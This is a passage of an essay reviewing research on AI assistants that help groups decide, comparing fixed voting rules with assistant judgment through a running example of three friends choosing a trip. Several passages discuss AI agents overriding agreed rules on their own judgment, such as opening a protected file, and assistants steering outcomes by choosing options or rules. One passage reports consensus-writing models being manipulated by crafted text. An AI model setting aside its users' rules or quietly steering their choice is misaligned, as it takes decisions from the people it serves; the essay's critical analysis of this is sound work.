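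These figures probably overstate how well the system works. It keeps its best option until another scores higher, so the design should produce some improvement over the rounds, and a language model assigns the scores. With four attendees, the single attempt from written preferences averaged 1.81 out of 3, compared with 1.50 for four rounds of chat. Even in the meetings of five, about a third of the attendees got nothing they had asked for. Simulated employees are also easier to deal with than real ones, who, as Papachristou and colleagues point out, change their minds, get tired, worry about privacy and misstate their preferences to get their way.

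They also asked 45 employees of a technology company to rate the two options the system had proposed in the first round for one invented meeting with three attendees. Each employee took the viewpoint of one attendee. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the system an average of 3.5 for taking that attendee's preferences into account and 3.1 for how well the options reflected everyone's preferences. These ratings are lukewarm, and they come from people who would never have to attend the meeting.

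*MAP* (Lee, Choi and Mutlu, 2025) divides the work differently. Its system has three stages, taken from research on conflict resolution: gathering what the users want, making a plan that deals with conflicts, and revising the plan in response to feedback. Users write their preferences and schedules into documents. One agent (a language model with its own instructions and tools) searches these documents, a second checks that nothing about any user is missing, and a third makes the plan and explains it on request.

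They compared this with a single GPT-4 agent on three tasks: booking meeting rooms, running a care robot, and setting the temperature in a shared house. Each task had three users, 60 preferences and schedule entries, and 12 conflicts. The single agent retrieved only about half of the entries and resolved about 30% of the conflicts in the worst case, while MAP did much better on all three tasks. Both models in these studies are now old, and current ones would probably miss fewer entries, but the comparison still shows that many apparent failures of judgment were failures to notice a conflict.

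Lee, Choi and Mutlu also interviewed 12 people who had used MAP to make weekly plans for hypothetical groups. Ten thought that finding and resolving conflicts was a good job for AI, because people find it draining. But one complained that the system sometimes favored the participant and sometimes the roommate, and said "this unpredictability makes it hard to work with or plan around." Cai had a similar worry about Ana.

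Neither system leaves all the weighing of preferences to the model. In the meeting scheduler, a formula takes the options that meet at least one preference for the largest number of members, then picks the one with the highest average score. The instructions for MAP's room-booking task rank client consultations first, then team meetings, then brainstorming sessions. In the care-robot task, the robot must serve residents in alphabetical order when their requests conflict. Only the shared-house task has no stated order of priority. So the two studies are good evidence that a language model can gather and interpret people's wishes, but weaker evidence that it can be trusted to decide whose wishes should give way.

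### Cases that a rule doesn't fit

People adopt a rule for some purpose, and the rule never fits that purpose exactly. A rule is over-inclusive when it applies to cases its purpose doesn't cover, and under-inclusive when it misses cases its purpose does cover. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a road sign reading "emergency vehicles only". Taken literally, the sign excludes an ordinary car bringing doctors to the scene and allows an ambulance whose driver is paying a social visit.

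The friends' rules have the same problem. Suppose each of them may strike one trip, so that nobody has to go on a trip they can't face. This rule is over-inclusive because it also lets Ben strike a trip over the hotel's wallpaper. It is also under-inclusive, since one strike isn't enough if Cai can't face either the boat or the ski trip. A rotation might give Cai the choice for a weekend when Cai is in the hospital. The care robot's alphabetical order is predictable, and fair in that it doesn't depend on anybody's mood, but it would serve Alice's tea before helping Zoe to her doctor's appointment. An assistant with any sense of what each rule is for could avoid these mistakes.

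Defenders of rules would say that the friends should write a better rule, one that allows extra strikes for medical reasons and postpones a turn when somebody is ill. That works for problems they foresee, but Levine and colleagues argue that people can't define rules precisely enough to cover every case, and that trying would defeat the point of having a simple rule. Still, showing that rules fit some cases poorly doesn't show that the assistant's judgment is better. The assistant makes mistakes too, and following a rule may lead to fewer mistakes, even if some of them are silly.

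### Reasons that a rating leaves out

Suppose the friends are choosing a restaurant, and Ana and Ben both rate a seafood place 2 out of 10, Ana because she finds seafood dull and Ben because he is allergic to shellfish. The additive rule and even least misery treat the two ratings identically, although eating there could put Ben in the hospital. An assistant that reads "I'm allergic" can rule the place out, or check whether the kitchen can cook safely for him.

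Some reasons aren't preferences. If Ana and Ben promised Cai last year that Cai would choose the next trip, the promise matters even if all three rate the trips exactly as they would have without it. No way of adding up the ratings will take account of the promise, because it is about what the friends owe one another. An assistant that knows about the promise can remind them of it.

Reasons told in private can help too. Cai may not want to tell the group that the flight is too expensive, but might tell an assistant. The meeting scheduler's private chats allow for this, although Papachristou and colleagues warn that the system could reveal such a secret when it explains its choice. Some of the employees they surveyed shared this concern.

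A group can respond by adding the important reasons to its rule. For example, the rule could exclude any restaurant that is unsafe for a member before votes are counted. For allergies this seems better than leaving the matter to judgment, because nobody wants an assistant to weigh one member's allergy against Ana's preference for oysters. Promises are harder to write into a rule in advance because they vary so much.

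Giving an assistant more to consider may also not lead to better decisions. When the meeting scheduler used only people's schedule preferences, the share of attendees with at least one preference met roughly doubled between the first and fourth rounds. When the researchers added the database of roles and working relationships, and requirements about who had to attend, that share rose by less than half. Some of the difference was unavoidable, since a meeting that has to suit the chief executive leaves fewer times for everyone else. But the researchers also found that the model was not very good at handling this kind of structured information.

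### Options that nobody listed

Every rule in the previous section chooses from a list, so if the list contains only trips A, B and C, the friends will go on one of them even if they would all be happier somewhere else. An assistant that has read the chat might suggest trip D, a cottage by the sea where Ana and Ben can hire a boat for a day while Cai stays on the beach. Suppose Ana rates D at 8, Ben at 7 and Cai at 8. These ratings add up to 23, against 19 for the best of the original trips, and the lowest is 7, against 5.

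This is probably the strongest practical argument for involving an assistant. The list of options often matters more than how the group chooses from it, and people arguing over three trips tend to stop looking for a fourth. The meeting scheduler does something similar on a small scale. In one example, it proposes a morning and an afternoon meeting, and when a member prefers the morning, it suggests 9 or 10 a.m.

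But an assistant can suggest an option without making the choice. Once trip D is on the list, the friends can apply the additive rule or least misery, and both pick D. The argument therefore supports asking an assistant for ideas, and it doesn't show that the assistant should decide. Under majority rule, though, A would still win after D was added, because Ana rates A 9 and D 8, and Ben rates A 8 and D 7.

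More suggestions aren't always better. In simulated meetings of five people, the scheduler met at least one preference for 65% of attendees when it proposed two options per round, 56% with three and 60% with four. Papachristou and colleagues think extra options split members between different favorites, which makes it harder to know what to improve. Even so, most of the employees they surveyed wanted three options.

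### Friends who talk instead of voting

Friends choosing a restaurant probably don't hold a formal vote very often. Somebody suggests a place, somebody else hesitates, and they settle on another. Asking them to vote could feel cold and might turn a mild difference of opinion into a contest. On this view, assistant judgment fits the way friends already decide, while a group-chosen rule is a procedure they would adopt only because they were using a machine.

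I think this argument is weaker than it looks. When friends talk a decision through, each of them can object until the end, and the result stands because they all accept it. An assistant that reads the chat and announces an answer replaces that conversation. Making suggestions and letting the friends agree would be closer to how they usually decide. Friends also use informal rules without calling them rules, such as "you chose last time".

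Small communities can be quite formal about recurring decisions when a lot depends on them. Levine, Chater and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-rational contractualism*, mention fishing communities that negotiated their own norms for sharing a limited catch. Human judgment isn't always even-handed. The administrators whom Papachristou and colleagues surveyed, who spend about 70% of their working time coordinating events, weigh executives' attendance, travel, budgets and available rooms, and give priority to the needs of whoever owns the meeting. That may be sensible in an office, but friends might not want their assistant to do the same.

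### Rules as cheap approximations of agreement

The most developed argument for letting judgment override a rule is resource-rational contractualism. Contractualism is the view that people with conflicting interests should do what they would all agree to under fair conditions. Ideally they would discuss each decision with full information and unlimited time. Levine, Chater and colleagues argue that, because this is rarely possible, people use shortcuts, such as imagining how the discussion would go or settling on one standard for many cases. People are "resource-rational" in that they choose a shortcut by weighing its accuracy against the effort it takes. On this account, a rule is a low-effort approximation of an agreement, and it loses its authority when the parties clearly wouldn't have agreed to what it requires.

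Levine and colleagues propose that AI systems should work in the same way. To define the ideal agreement, they use a solution that the mathematician John Nash gave to the problem of bargaining. Let $\Delta u_i(x)$ be how much member $i$ gains from arrangement $x$, compared with what happens if there is no agreement. The ideal is the arrangement with the largest product of gains:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x} \prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x)$$

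If the three friends each rate staying at home at 0, the product of their gains from the original trips is 5 × 4 × 10 = 200 for C, 6 × 5 × 6 = 180 for B, and 0 for A, because Cai gains nothing from it. C is the ideal agreement. If Ana and Ben would instead be fairly content at home and rate it at 3, while Cai still rates it at 0, the product falls to 2 × 1 × 10 = 20 for C and 3 × 2 × 6 = 36 for B. B is then the ideal agreement, even though the nine trip ratings have not changed. The friends' rules did not take into account how much each of them valued staying at home, but an assistant could ask.

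The example also shows why someone might reject this ideal. Cai gets a worse trip in the second case because Ana and Ben have less to lose if the plan collapses. Levine, Chater and colleagues acknowledge that the bargaining solution gives less to people in a weak position, and that many of us think such people are owed something anyway. Friends might well think that the person who most needs a holiday should get more say rather than less.

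Simulating a negotiation takes effort, so the assistant doesn't do it every time. It chooses the method $m$ that gives the highest expected benefit after subtracting the method's cost $C$:

$$\max_{m} \; E\left[\,\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\right]$$

Here $x_m$ is the arrangement that method $m$ produces. Levine and colleagues tell the model to follow a rule when the case is ordinary or the stakes are low, and to simulate a negotiation when the case is unusual and the stakes are at least moderate. The friends' film night would go by the rule, and a holiday that clashes with Cai's operation would go to a simulated negotiation. People seem to do something similar. In *Resource rational moral judgment*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2023) found that people relied less on a general rule as the stakes rose, although the evidence for the language models of the time was mixed. A commentary,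 *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), argues that computing capacity alone doesn't explain which process people use. Some friends may keep to a rule because they like having one.

Levine and colleagues tested their proposal on 240 stories in which an AI agent must decide whether to break a common rule, for example by opening a protected file belonging to a research collaborator whom nobody can reach. In the unusual half of the stories, breaking the rule does little harm and benefits everybody, including the person the rule protects. In the ordinary half, it does more harm and benefits only the rule-breaker. Four models answered under different instructions. When told to apply rules, they used little computation and did well on the ordinary stories but badly on the unusual ones. When told to simulate a negotiation, they were nearly perfect on both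 but used the most computation. When allowed to choose between the two methods, they came out in between, and usually saved the negotiation for the unusual stories.

The result shows that a model can tell an ordinary case from an unusual one when a story makes the harms and benefits plain. It is weaker evidence on whether overriding the rule was right, because the researchers wrote the answer key themselves and based it on mutual benefit, which the negotiation instructions also told the models to look for.

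The stories also differ from the friends' situation in two ways that favor rules. First, the rules in the stories are general ones, like leaving other people's property alone, and the people in the stories hadn't agreed on them for the purpose. A group-chosen rule is an actual agreement among the people it affects, and it seems odd for an assistant to set it aside because of an agreement it has only imagined. Second, the friends, unlike the missing collaborator, can usually be reached by message. Levine and colleagues have an example closer to the friends' situation. A town bans noise after 10 p.m., but an exception for a New Year's Eve party is justified because all the affected neighbors have been invited and have actually consented. By the same reasoning, an assistant that thinks the friends' rule has gone wrong should ask them.

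### Exceptions, misread stakes and quiet members

Even an assistant that spots most misfires can do more harm than good by overriding a rule. Suppose the rule gives a bad result in a share $u$ of decisions. The assistant recognizes and corrects a share $h$ of these, but it also wrongly sets the rule aside in a share $f$ of the ordinary decisions. Overriding reduces the number of bad decisions only if

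$$u\,h > (1-u)\,f$$

If the rule gives the wrong result once in twenty decisions and the assistant catches 80% of those errors, it breaks even when it wrongly intervenes in about 4% of ordinary cases. If the rule is wrong once in five decisions, the assistant can wrongly intervene in up to 20% of ordinary cases. Judgment is therefore most useful to a group with a crude rule, and can easily make things worse for a group whose rule works well. These numbers are only illustrations, but an assistant that often handles exceptions well may still not be good enough.

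The members would also make the assistant's task harder. Once they know that unusual cases get special treatment, whoever is about to lose has a reason to call the case unusual. Ben's tight budget, Ana's difficult month at work and Cai's seasickness may all be real, and the friends could end up arguing about every trip as if they had no rule. The negotiation instructions in the experiment assume this problem away by telling the model that its answer won't necessarily set a precedent, since the parties can renegotiate each new case. But a group that wanted a rule so it could stop arguing was hoping to avoid renegotiating each case.

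A defender of judgment can answer that the assistant does the renegotiating so the friends don't have to. That is true as long as they accept the results. The MAP user who found the system unpredictable had trouble accepting its results, and different assistants may balance the same wishes differently.

The assistant may also misjudge how much something matters. The meeting scheduler, for example, scores an option by how many of a member's preferences it meets, and every preference counts the same. If Cai asks for a trip in May, a room with a view and no boats, a week on a boat in May with a sea view scores 2 out of 3, and the formula would count Cai as satisfied. Some employees in the survey said more generally that a few preferences might deserve more weight, and they also disagreed about whether an option met a given person's needs. A newer model with freer instructions would probably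 treat "no boats" as more important than the view. Whether assistants estimate stakes reliably is a separate question, but a rating would at least come from Cai.

A particular worry is that the assistant will underrate quiet members' preferences. Suppose Ana writes five paragraphs about sailing, Ben writes two lines, and Cai, who dislikes making a fuss, writes "happy with whatever". An assistant that goes by what people write could easily conclude that Ana cares most. Repetition may have a similar effect. Papachristou and colleagues warn that a member could sway their system by putting the same preference in several different ways. They found that rewording everyone's preferences barely changed the results, but they didn't test what happens when one member repeats a preference. They suggest limiting how far the system considers any one member's preferences, which amounts to adding a rule.

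Judgment can also help someone like Cai. A rating form gives every member the same space, but Cai might be as polite on the form as in the chat and give the boat a 5. An assistant could ask privately whether "whatever" includes a week at sea. The meeting scheduler talks to each member in every round, which helps quiet people, although its designers suggest cutting costs by following up less with members who seem to have firm preferences. This all depends on the assistant being able to reach Cai. If only Ana is typing, the assistant has only what she tells it about the others. It may then produce a sensible-sounding plan without anybody noticing that Cai never answered, whereas a table of ratings would at least show an empty column.

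## Arrangements that combine a rule with judgment

The meeting scheduler described above combines the two approaches, since a language model writes the options and a formula chooses among them. On this third view, a joint decision consists of several jobs, such as finding out what each member wants, thinking of options and deciding how much each member counts, and the assistant doesn't have to do them all. A group can give the assistant the jobs that require understanding language and settle the rest by rule. Each job the assistant does gives it some influence over the result, so it matters which jobs the group hands over.

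### Estimated interests and fixed weights

Suppose the three friends agree that their wishes will count equally, then describe those wishes in a chat. The assistant estimates how much each friend would enjoy each trip, and a formula averages the estimates. The assistant uses judgment only to interpret the messages, since the friends have already set the weights.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, make the most detailed case for separating two jobs, estimating how satisfied each person would be and deciding how much weight to give each one. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to plan group trips, and this training requires a score for every plan the model produces. Usually a second language model, the judge, does both jobs at once by giving each plan one overall score. The judge isn't told what weights to use, so they can change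 between evaluations of the same plan. Zheng and colleagues call this weighting noise.

The judge could favor either trip A or trip B by changing the weights, without changing its estimates of how much anyone would enjoy them. With equal weights, both trips average 5.67. Moving a tenth of the total weight from Ana to Cai lowers trip A to 4.77, because Ana loves it and Cai would hate it. Moving the same weight the other way raises trip A to 6.57. Trip B stays at 5.67 in both cases, because Ana and Cai like it equally.

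Zheng and colleagues write the judge's score as

$$\hat{R} = \sum_i (w_i + \eta_i)(u_i + \delta_i) + \epsilon$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight that traveler $i$ should have and $u_i$ is how satisfied he or she would really be. The errors are $\delta_i$ in estimating the satisfaction, $\eta_i$ in the weight, and $\epsilon$ for anything else. The weights always add up to 1, so whatever one traveler gains in weight the others lose. If all the weights drift by similar amounts, with variance $\sigma_\eta^2$, the drift adds this much variance to the score of a plan for $n$ travelers:

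$$\frac{n^2}{n-1}\;\sigma_\eta^2\;\mathrm{Var}_i[u_i]$$

The last factor is the spread of satisfaction among the travelers. If everyone is equally happy with a plan, the weights make no difference and the noise disappears. The noise most affects plans that delight some travelers and disappoint others. The first factor is 4 for two travelers, 4.5 for three and about 9 for eight. This increase doesn't prove that the noise is worse in large groups, because each person's weight is smaller there and may drift less. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the noise stops growing with group size if the drift shrinks fast enough.

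To measure how much a plan's wording and order affect its score, the researchers took five real requests for group trips, adapted each for two, three, five and eight travelers, and prepared a good, a middling and a poor plan for every version. They then produced 55 variants of each of these 60 plans without changing the content, for instance by discussing the travelers in a different order. Three language models scored every variant from 1 to 10. For the good and middling plans, the variance of the scores rose from 0.59 with two travelers to 1.10 with eight. The variance did not grow for the poor plans, probably because their scores were already near the bottom. One request was for a weekend trip for a photographer, someone with limited mobility and someone with a tight schedule. Changing only the order in which the plan discussed them moved one model's score from 3.5 to 5.5, and another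 model's scores ranged from 3.5 to 8.3.

Most of this instability comes from unsteady estimates of satisfaction rather than from drifting weights. To isolate the effect of the weights, the researchers had one judge state a weight and a satisfaction score for each traveler, then recalculated the totals with equal weights. As the group grew from two travelers to eight, the variance rose by 58% under the judge's own weights and by 20% under equal weights. Drifting weights explained only 2% to 7% of the total variance. Still, with eight travelers the drift moved a plan's score by 14% of a standard deviation on average, and by more than 38% in one case out of twenty, which is enough to reverse a close comparison.

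Averaging many judgments would smooth out the random part of the drift, but the average would settle on the judge's usual weights, which may not be the ones anybody wanted. The researchers' own method, DecompR, instead fixes the weights before the judge sees any plan. The idea comes from bargaining theory: a traveler who gives up more by joining the group, compared with traveling alone, should count for more. Working out everyone's ideal solo trip would cost too much, so DecompR uses how hard each traveler is to please as a substitute. It adds up the traveler's firm requirements, softer preferences (at a discount) and conflicts with other travelers to get a difficulty score $d_i$. The weights are then

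$$w_i = \frac{e^{d_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{d_j/\tau}}$$

where a larger $\tau$ brings them closer to equality. In the researchers' illustration, $\tau$ is 2 and three travelers have difficulty scores of 5, 1 and 3, which gives them weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. A plan that satisfies them at 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80 scores 0.72 with equal weights but only 0.55 with these, because it neglects the traveler who is hardest to please.

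DecompR estimates each traveler's satisfaction with a plan, without weighing travelers against each other. Software checks the facts and firm requirements, and a language model assesses the softer preferences. Zheng and colleagues trained the same model with each of four scoring methods and tested the resulting models on 650 group-travel tasks. The table compares DecompR with the single overall score and with the model before this training.

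| Scoring method | Group utility | Group fairness | Fairness on easy tasks | Fairness on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecompR | 7.07 | 49.82 | 60.10 | 39.84 |
| One overall score | 6.50 | 46.42 | 58.52 | 35.82 |
| Before training | 6.17 | 48.11 | 60.50 | 37.69 |

Training on a single overall score made the plans more useful to the group but less fair, and so did the two methods left out of the table, a rubric and a checklist. Only DecompR improved both utility and fairness. Its fairness lead over the single score grew from 2.7% on easy tasks to 11.2% on hard ones. Zheng and colleagues conclude that its advantage increases with difficulty, but its utility lead shrank from 11.2% to 5.8%.

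It's also unclear how much of the gain came from fixing the weights. DecompR estimates satisfaction more carefully than the other three methods, and none of them combined equally careful estimates with equal weights. In the stability test, equal weights did about as well as DecompR's weights. Zheng and colleagues tested only travel planning, and they note that where no tools exist to check facts, more of the score has to come from a language model's estimates.

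A group that uses this arrangement still relies on the assistant to read its members correctly. In DecompR itself, the weights come from the designers' formula, not from the travelers, and the formula gives more weight to anyone who makes demands. Suppose all three friends start with a difficulty score of 1, and Ana adds four firm requirements worth 1 point each. With $\tau$ at 5, the value used in training, her weight rises from a third to 53%. Cai, who wrote "happy with whatever", gets less weight for being easygoing. If the friends set the weights themselves, Ana can't raise hers this way, though the assistant might still misread "whatever".

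### Options from the assistant, choice by vote

The best-known system in which an assistant writes the options and a voting rule chooses is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers built to help people find common ground on political questions. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes how it works. About five people each write a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many statements that the group might endorse. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings. The researchers chose a rule under which near-identical candidates can't split the vote,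 which would have prevented the problem in the example of the Chinese restaurant with two floors.

Up to this point, all the votes have been simulated. The members then rank a handful of the statements themselves, and the same rule picks a winner. They write criticisms of the winning statement, the assistant drafts revised statements, and they rank those too. The assistant therefore decides what is on the ballot and guesses how people will vote, the designers decide how to count the votes, and the members make the final choice from the statements they are offered.

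The researchers compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups. Members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had instructions and were promised a bonus, but they weren't professionals. In other groups, members preferred the revised statement to the first one about two-thirds of the time, and unanimous agreement rose from 23% of groups to 39% in one set of discussions. Agreement didn't rise when people only read one another's opinions.

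The treatment of minorities is more relevant to Cai. In discussions where people disagreed, the minority averaged 29% of the group. Tessler and colleagues estimated from the wording that minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The criticism round apparently helped people who had lost the first vote. Outside raters, however, saw no difference in whether the machine's and the human mediators' statements included the minority view.

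These results apply only partly to the friends' decision. A group statement can record a disagreement or combine parts of different views, but the friends can't spend the same weekend both on a boat and in the mountains.

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2025) revisit experiments that removed parts of the system, and report that the simulated election contributed most to people's endorsement of the statements. So predicting each member's preferences and counting them by a rule did more than good drafting alone. But the predictions can be wrong, and they may be worse for people who struggle to put their views into words or who write in non-standard English. The system also did nothing to ensure a varied ballot except avoid exact repeats of a statement.

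Members can also try to influence the drafting. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tests ordinary language models that write consensus statements and finds them widely vulnerable to text designed to amplify one view or erase another. The models were especially vulnerable when opinion was closely divided, which is when a group most needs a reliable procedure.

The most likely failure in this arrangement is that the assistant steers the result through its choice of options. If it never thinks of the seaside cottage, trip D, the additive rule correctly picks trip C, with 19 points, although D would have scored 23, and the friends can't see what they missed. An assistant that favored sailing could sway the result by choosing which trips to list, without changing any votes. Economists have studied this kind of power for decades. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization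 (DAO) Governance* (2026) summarizes their work as showing that whoever formulates the alternatives has power even when a majority makes the final decision. In company votes, management-sponsored proposals pass at very high rates.

An assistant can influence a decision even when it doesn't choose the options. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people, in groups of three, divide $7,200 in real donations among nine charities. The groups held five-minute discussions, most of them facilitated by a language model, and each person then chose a division alone. The facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, but they shifted the share of some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. That effect is modest, but an assistant that also drew up the list of options would probably have more influence.

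The obvious protection is to let members add options. The friends could each put one trip on the list and have the assistant add two. A more formal scheme, *Propose or Vote* (2025), leaves the assistant out of proposing. If two members make proposals, the others vote between the two proposals. If only one member does, that proposal wins, and if nobody does, the outcome is chosen at random. Among three friends, the third would often decide alone, so the scheme seems better suited to larger groups.

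*Generative Social Choice* (2023) also offers a theoretical way to protect minorities on the ballot. It uses a language model to write statements and estimate how much each person would agree with them, and proves that a voting procedure can then select a set of statements that represents the participants proportionally. The paper reports a trial with 100 people and a set of five statements. The guarantee depends on accurate answers from the model, and it applies to a set of statements, whereas the friends need one trip. The method could still help draw up their shortlist.

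### A rule chosen for each case

An assistant can also choose the rule and let the rule determine the decision. *Consensus vs. Dissent* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2026) describes a system that does this for restaurants. It works out from a table of ratings what each of six rules would recommend. The rules are majority, the additive rule, least misery, members choosing in turn, approval voting (which counts the ratings above a threshold) and "most pleasure" (which uses only the highest rating). A language model then scores each recommendation five times for fairness, how satisfied the members would be and how far they would agree with it. The system averages the scores and uses the rule with the highest average.

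The model had learned to give such scores from an earlier survey, in which 288 people rated recommendations for invented groups. To get more training material, the researchers had a larger model write explanations for the human scores. One of the base models gave nearly every recommendation a similar, rather high score before this training, but afterwards its scores varied about as much as people's.

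To test the system, Waterschoot and colleagues showed 284 new participants invented groups of five who had already been to three restaurants and needed a fourth. Each participant saw recommendations from one of the six rules, or from whichever rule the system had picked for that group. On a scale from −3 to 3, the system's picks averaged 0.82 for fairness, compared with 0.61 for the best single rule, taking turns. They also came first for expected agreement, with 0.81 against 0.76 for the additive rule. For satisfaction they came second, with 0.68 against 0.70 for taking turns, although according to the paper's abstract they came first.

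These differences are small, and across all the groups the choice of rule had no statistically significant effect on fairness. But when a group was split into two camps, the system's picks did significantly better than the additive rule on fairness and agreement. This fits the idea behind the system, since the additive rule scores well in general but can struggle with divided groups. When four members agreed and one didn't, the system always picked either the additive rule or taking turns.

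All the participants were outsiders judging fictional people, and the model had also learned from outsiders. The study therefore shows that the model can predict what observers will consider fair. It doesn't show whether the person who lost would agree. Choosing a restaurant required 30 separate model judgments, which could take several minutes.

The assistant has more discretion in this arrangement than it seems to. The friends' table gives trip A under majority, B under least misery and C under the additive rule. An assistant that may choose among the three rules can therefore send them on any of the trips and cite a respectable rule for it. It has less freedom than under pure judgment, because some rule has to produce the result, but on this table that requirement rules out none of the trips. The likely failure is rule-shopping, or choosing a rule for the result it gives, which the assistant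 may do without intending to. Waterschoot and colleagues have the model score the recommended restaurants, so it works backwards from outcomes to the rule.

The friends could reduce the problem by showing the assistant only the general pattern of the ratings, with the names removed, and requiring it to commit to a rule before it calculates any winners. They would lose some of the benefit, because the assistant could no longer compare the actual results. If the group chose the rule itself, or used a formal method to pick one, the assistant would have no discretion over the choice.

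### A default rule with exceptions on request

In the last arrangement, probably the most familiar in ordinary life, a stated rule applies unless a member asks for an exception. Suppose the friends agree on majority vote, with exceptions for health, money and earlier promises. The assistant collects the votes and, before announcing the result, privately asks each friend whether any of these grounds applies. Cai mentions getting seasick. The assistant confirms that trip A is a week on a boat and takes it off the list. It then applies majority rule to the remaining trips, and B beats C by two votes to one.

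Here the group decides the rule and the grounds for exceptions, each member decides whether to ask for one, and the assistant decides only whether a request fits the grounds. An exception removes a trip, and the rule still chooses the replacement. If the assistant could respond to Cai's seasickness by picking any trip, one request would leave the whole decision to its judgment. Unlike the model in the previous section's contractualist proposal, which itself recognizes that a case is unusual, the assistant here can't set the rule aside unless somebody asks.

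That restriction prevents some mistakes and allows others. Suppose again that a rule gives a bad result in 5 decisions out of 100. If somebody asks for an exception in 60% of those cases and the assistant grants 80% of the requests, exceptions prevent 2.4 bad decisions. Suppose the assistant also wrongly grants 30% of the requests made in the other 95 decisions, spoiling a good decision each time. If members ask in 5% of those 95 cases, exceptions spoil about 1.4 decisions and are worth allowing. If they ask in 20%, exceptions spoil 5.7, and the friends would do better without them. With these invented figures, the arrangement breaks even when members ask in about 8% of the 95 cases.

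The likely failure is that requests become routine, so the assistant should ask for them before it announces the result, when nobody knows who has lost. An appeal after the decision is a separate procedure and needs its own limits. The friends could also allow each person two requests a year. A quota makes people think before they ask, but it would be harsh on someone with a chronic illness, so they might exempt requests about health.

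Exceptions on request also favor people who are comfortable asking. Asking everyone the same question privately helps, though some people may still not answer frankly. Some exceptions don't need a request. The friends could agree that anyone who loses three votes in a row chooses next time. The assistant can apply that without judging anyone's reasons, but it only makes the rule longer and, like a rotation, doesn't account for how much each decision matters.

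### Judgment hidden inside the rule

Critics of these mixtures worry that the rule makes the assistant's judgment harder to notice. Suppose the friends use the additive rule on ratings that the assistant has estimated from their chat. Cai would rate trip C at 10, but the assistant reads Cai's message as a 7. Trip C's total drops from 19 to 16, so it loses to A and B, which have 17 each. The assistant can truthfully report that it added the numbers correctly and treated everyone equally. Because the result looks like arithmetic, the friends may be less likely to question it than if the assistant had said it was using its judgment.

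In a related criticism of the Habermas Machine, *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Palomo Hernández, 2026) argues that a system's targets, training data and method of counting all embody some idea of what deliberation is for. A neutral-looking vote at the end doesn't remove those choices. The charity experiment suggests that the worry about misplaced trust is realistic. Parisi and colleagues found that participants trusted the process more in the same conditions where the facilitators were shifting the donations. Participants also felt more included, although neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed that participation had become more equal. The experiment involved no voting rule, so it isn't direct evidence about arrangements that combine a rule with judgment, but it shows that people can't be relied on to notice when an assistant is influencing them.

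Supporters reply that the assistant would have to use judgment anyway. Without a rule, it still has to guess how much Cai likes trip C, but the guess is part of a general impression of what would suit the group. A mixture at least produces the guess as a separate number. If the assistant shows the friends its table before adding it up, Cai can say that the 7 should be a 10. Tessler and colleagues suggest something similar for the Habermas Machine, in which members could see and correct the rankings the system predicts for them. They also call the voting rule "a transparent lever" because people can change how it treats minorities without retraining the model.

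This reply is convincing for estimated ratings, provided the assistant shows them, because Cai can then correct a wrong number. It is less convincing where the assistant chooses the rule, although listing the winner under each rule would at least let the friends see how much depended on that choice. It is least convincing for options, because nobody can correct the rating of a cottage that the assistant never put on the list.

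## What assistants do when no rule is stated

Somebody has to set up each of the arrangements above, and many groups won't bother. They will paste in what everybody wants, write "pick one for us" and take the answer. The most direct evidence on what happens then is Du's August 2026 audit, which suggests that the answer depends on which model the group asks and, to a smaller extent, on chance.

### Two users, five options and three requests

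Du gave language models joint decisions in which two users had each rated the same five options, using two sets of 1,000 preference profiles. The first set used random whole-number ratings from 0 to 10. The second used real ratings from MovieLens, where people rate films from half a star to five stars, taken from pairs of people who had rated at least five of the same films. These people had never tried to choose a film together, but their ratings follow the patterns of real taste.

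In 600 profiles of each set, the additive rule and least misery select different options. Du fixed that number in advance, so it doesn't measure how often the two rules select different options in ordinary life. The other 400 profiles are controls. In 200 of them both users have the same favorite, and in the other 200 their favorites differ but both rules still select the same option.

Three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, answered every profile under three versions of the request, giving 18,000 answers. The first version asked for a joint recommendation without saying who should decide how to combine the preferences. In the second, the user kept rule authority, told the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, and asked it to consult the user if reasonable approaches could lead to different choices. In the third, the user delegated rule authority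 by letting the model pick a reasonable way to combine the preferences, and asked for a brief explanation. Another language model coded whether each answer settled on one option, without being told which model had written it. People who checked 270 of the answers agreed with the coding at least 98.5% of the time on the key points.

When the request didn't say who should choose the rule and the two rules favored different options, GPT named a single option in 93.3% of cases, Qwen in 96.1% and Claude in 97.9%. When the user reserved the choice of rule, GPT named a single option once in 1,200 cases, and the other two never did. When the user delegated that choice, all three named a single option every time. So the models leave the choice of rule to the user when asked to, but seldom do otherwise.

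In one of Du's profiles, the person asking rates option C at 1 and the other person rates it at 9, while both rate option D at 4. C has the higher total (10 to 8), but D has the higher minimum rating (4 to 1). When rule authority was left open, GPT recommended C because it had the highest total. When rule authority was delegated, GPT and Qwen recommended C and Claude recommended D. None of these answers is a mistake, but two friends using Claude would do something different from two friends with identical tastes using GPT.

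### Which option the models pick

The table shows the share of conflict cases in which each model picked the additive rule's winner, counting only answers that chose one option. Nearly all the other picks matched the least-misery rule's winner.

| Model | Random ratings, authority left open | Random ratings, authority delegated | Film ratings, authority left open | Film ratings, authority delegated |
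|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

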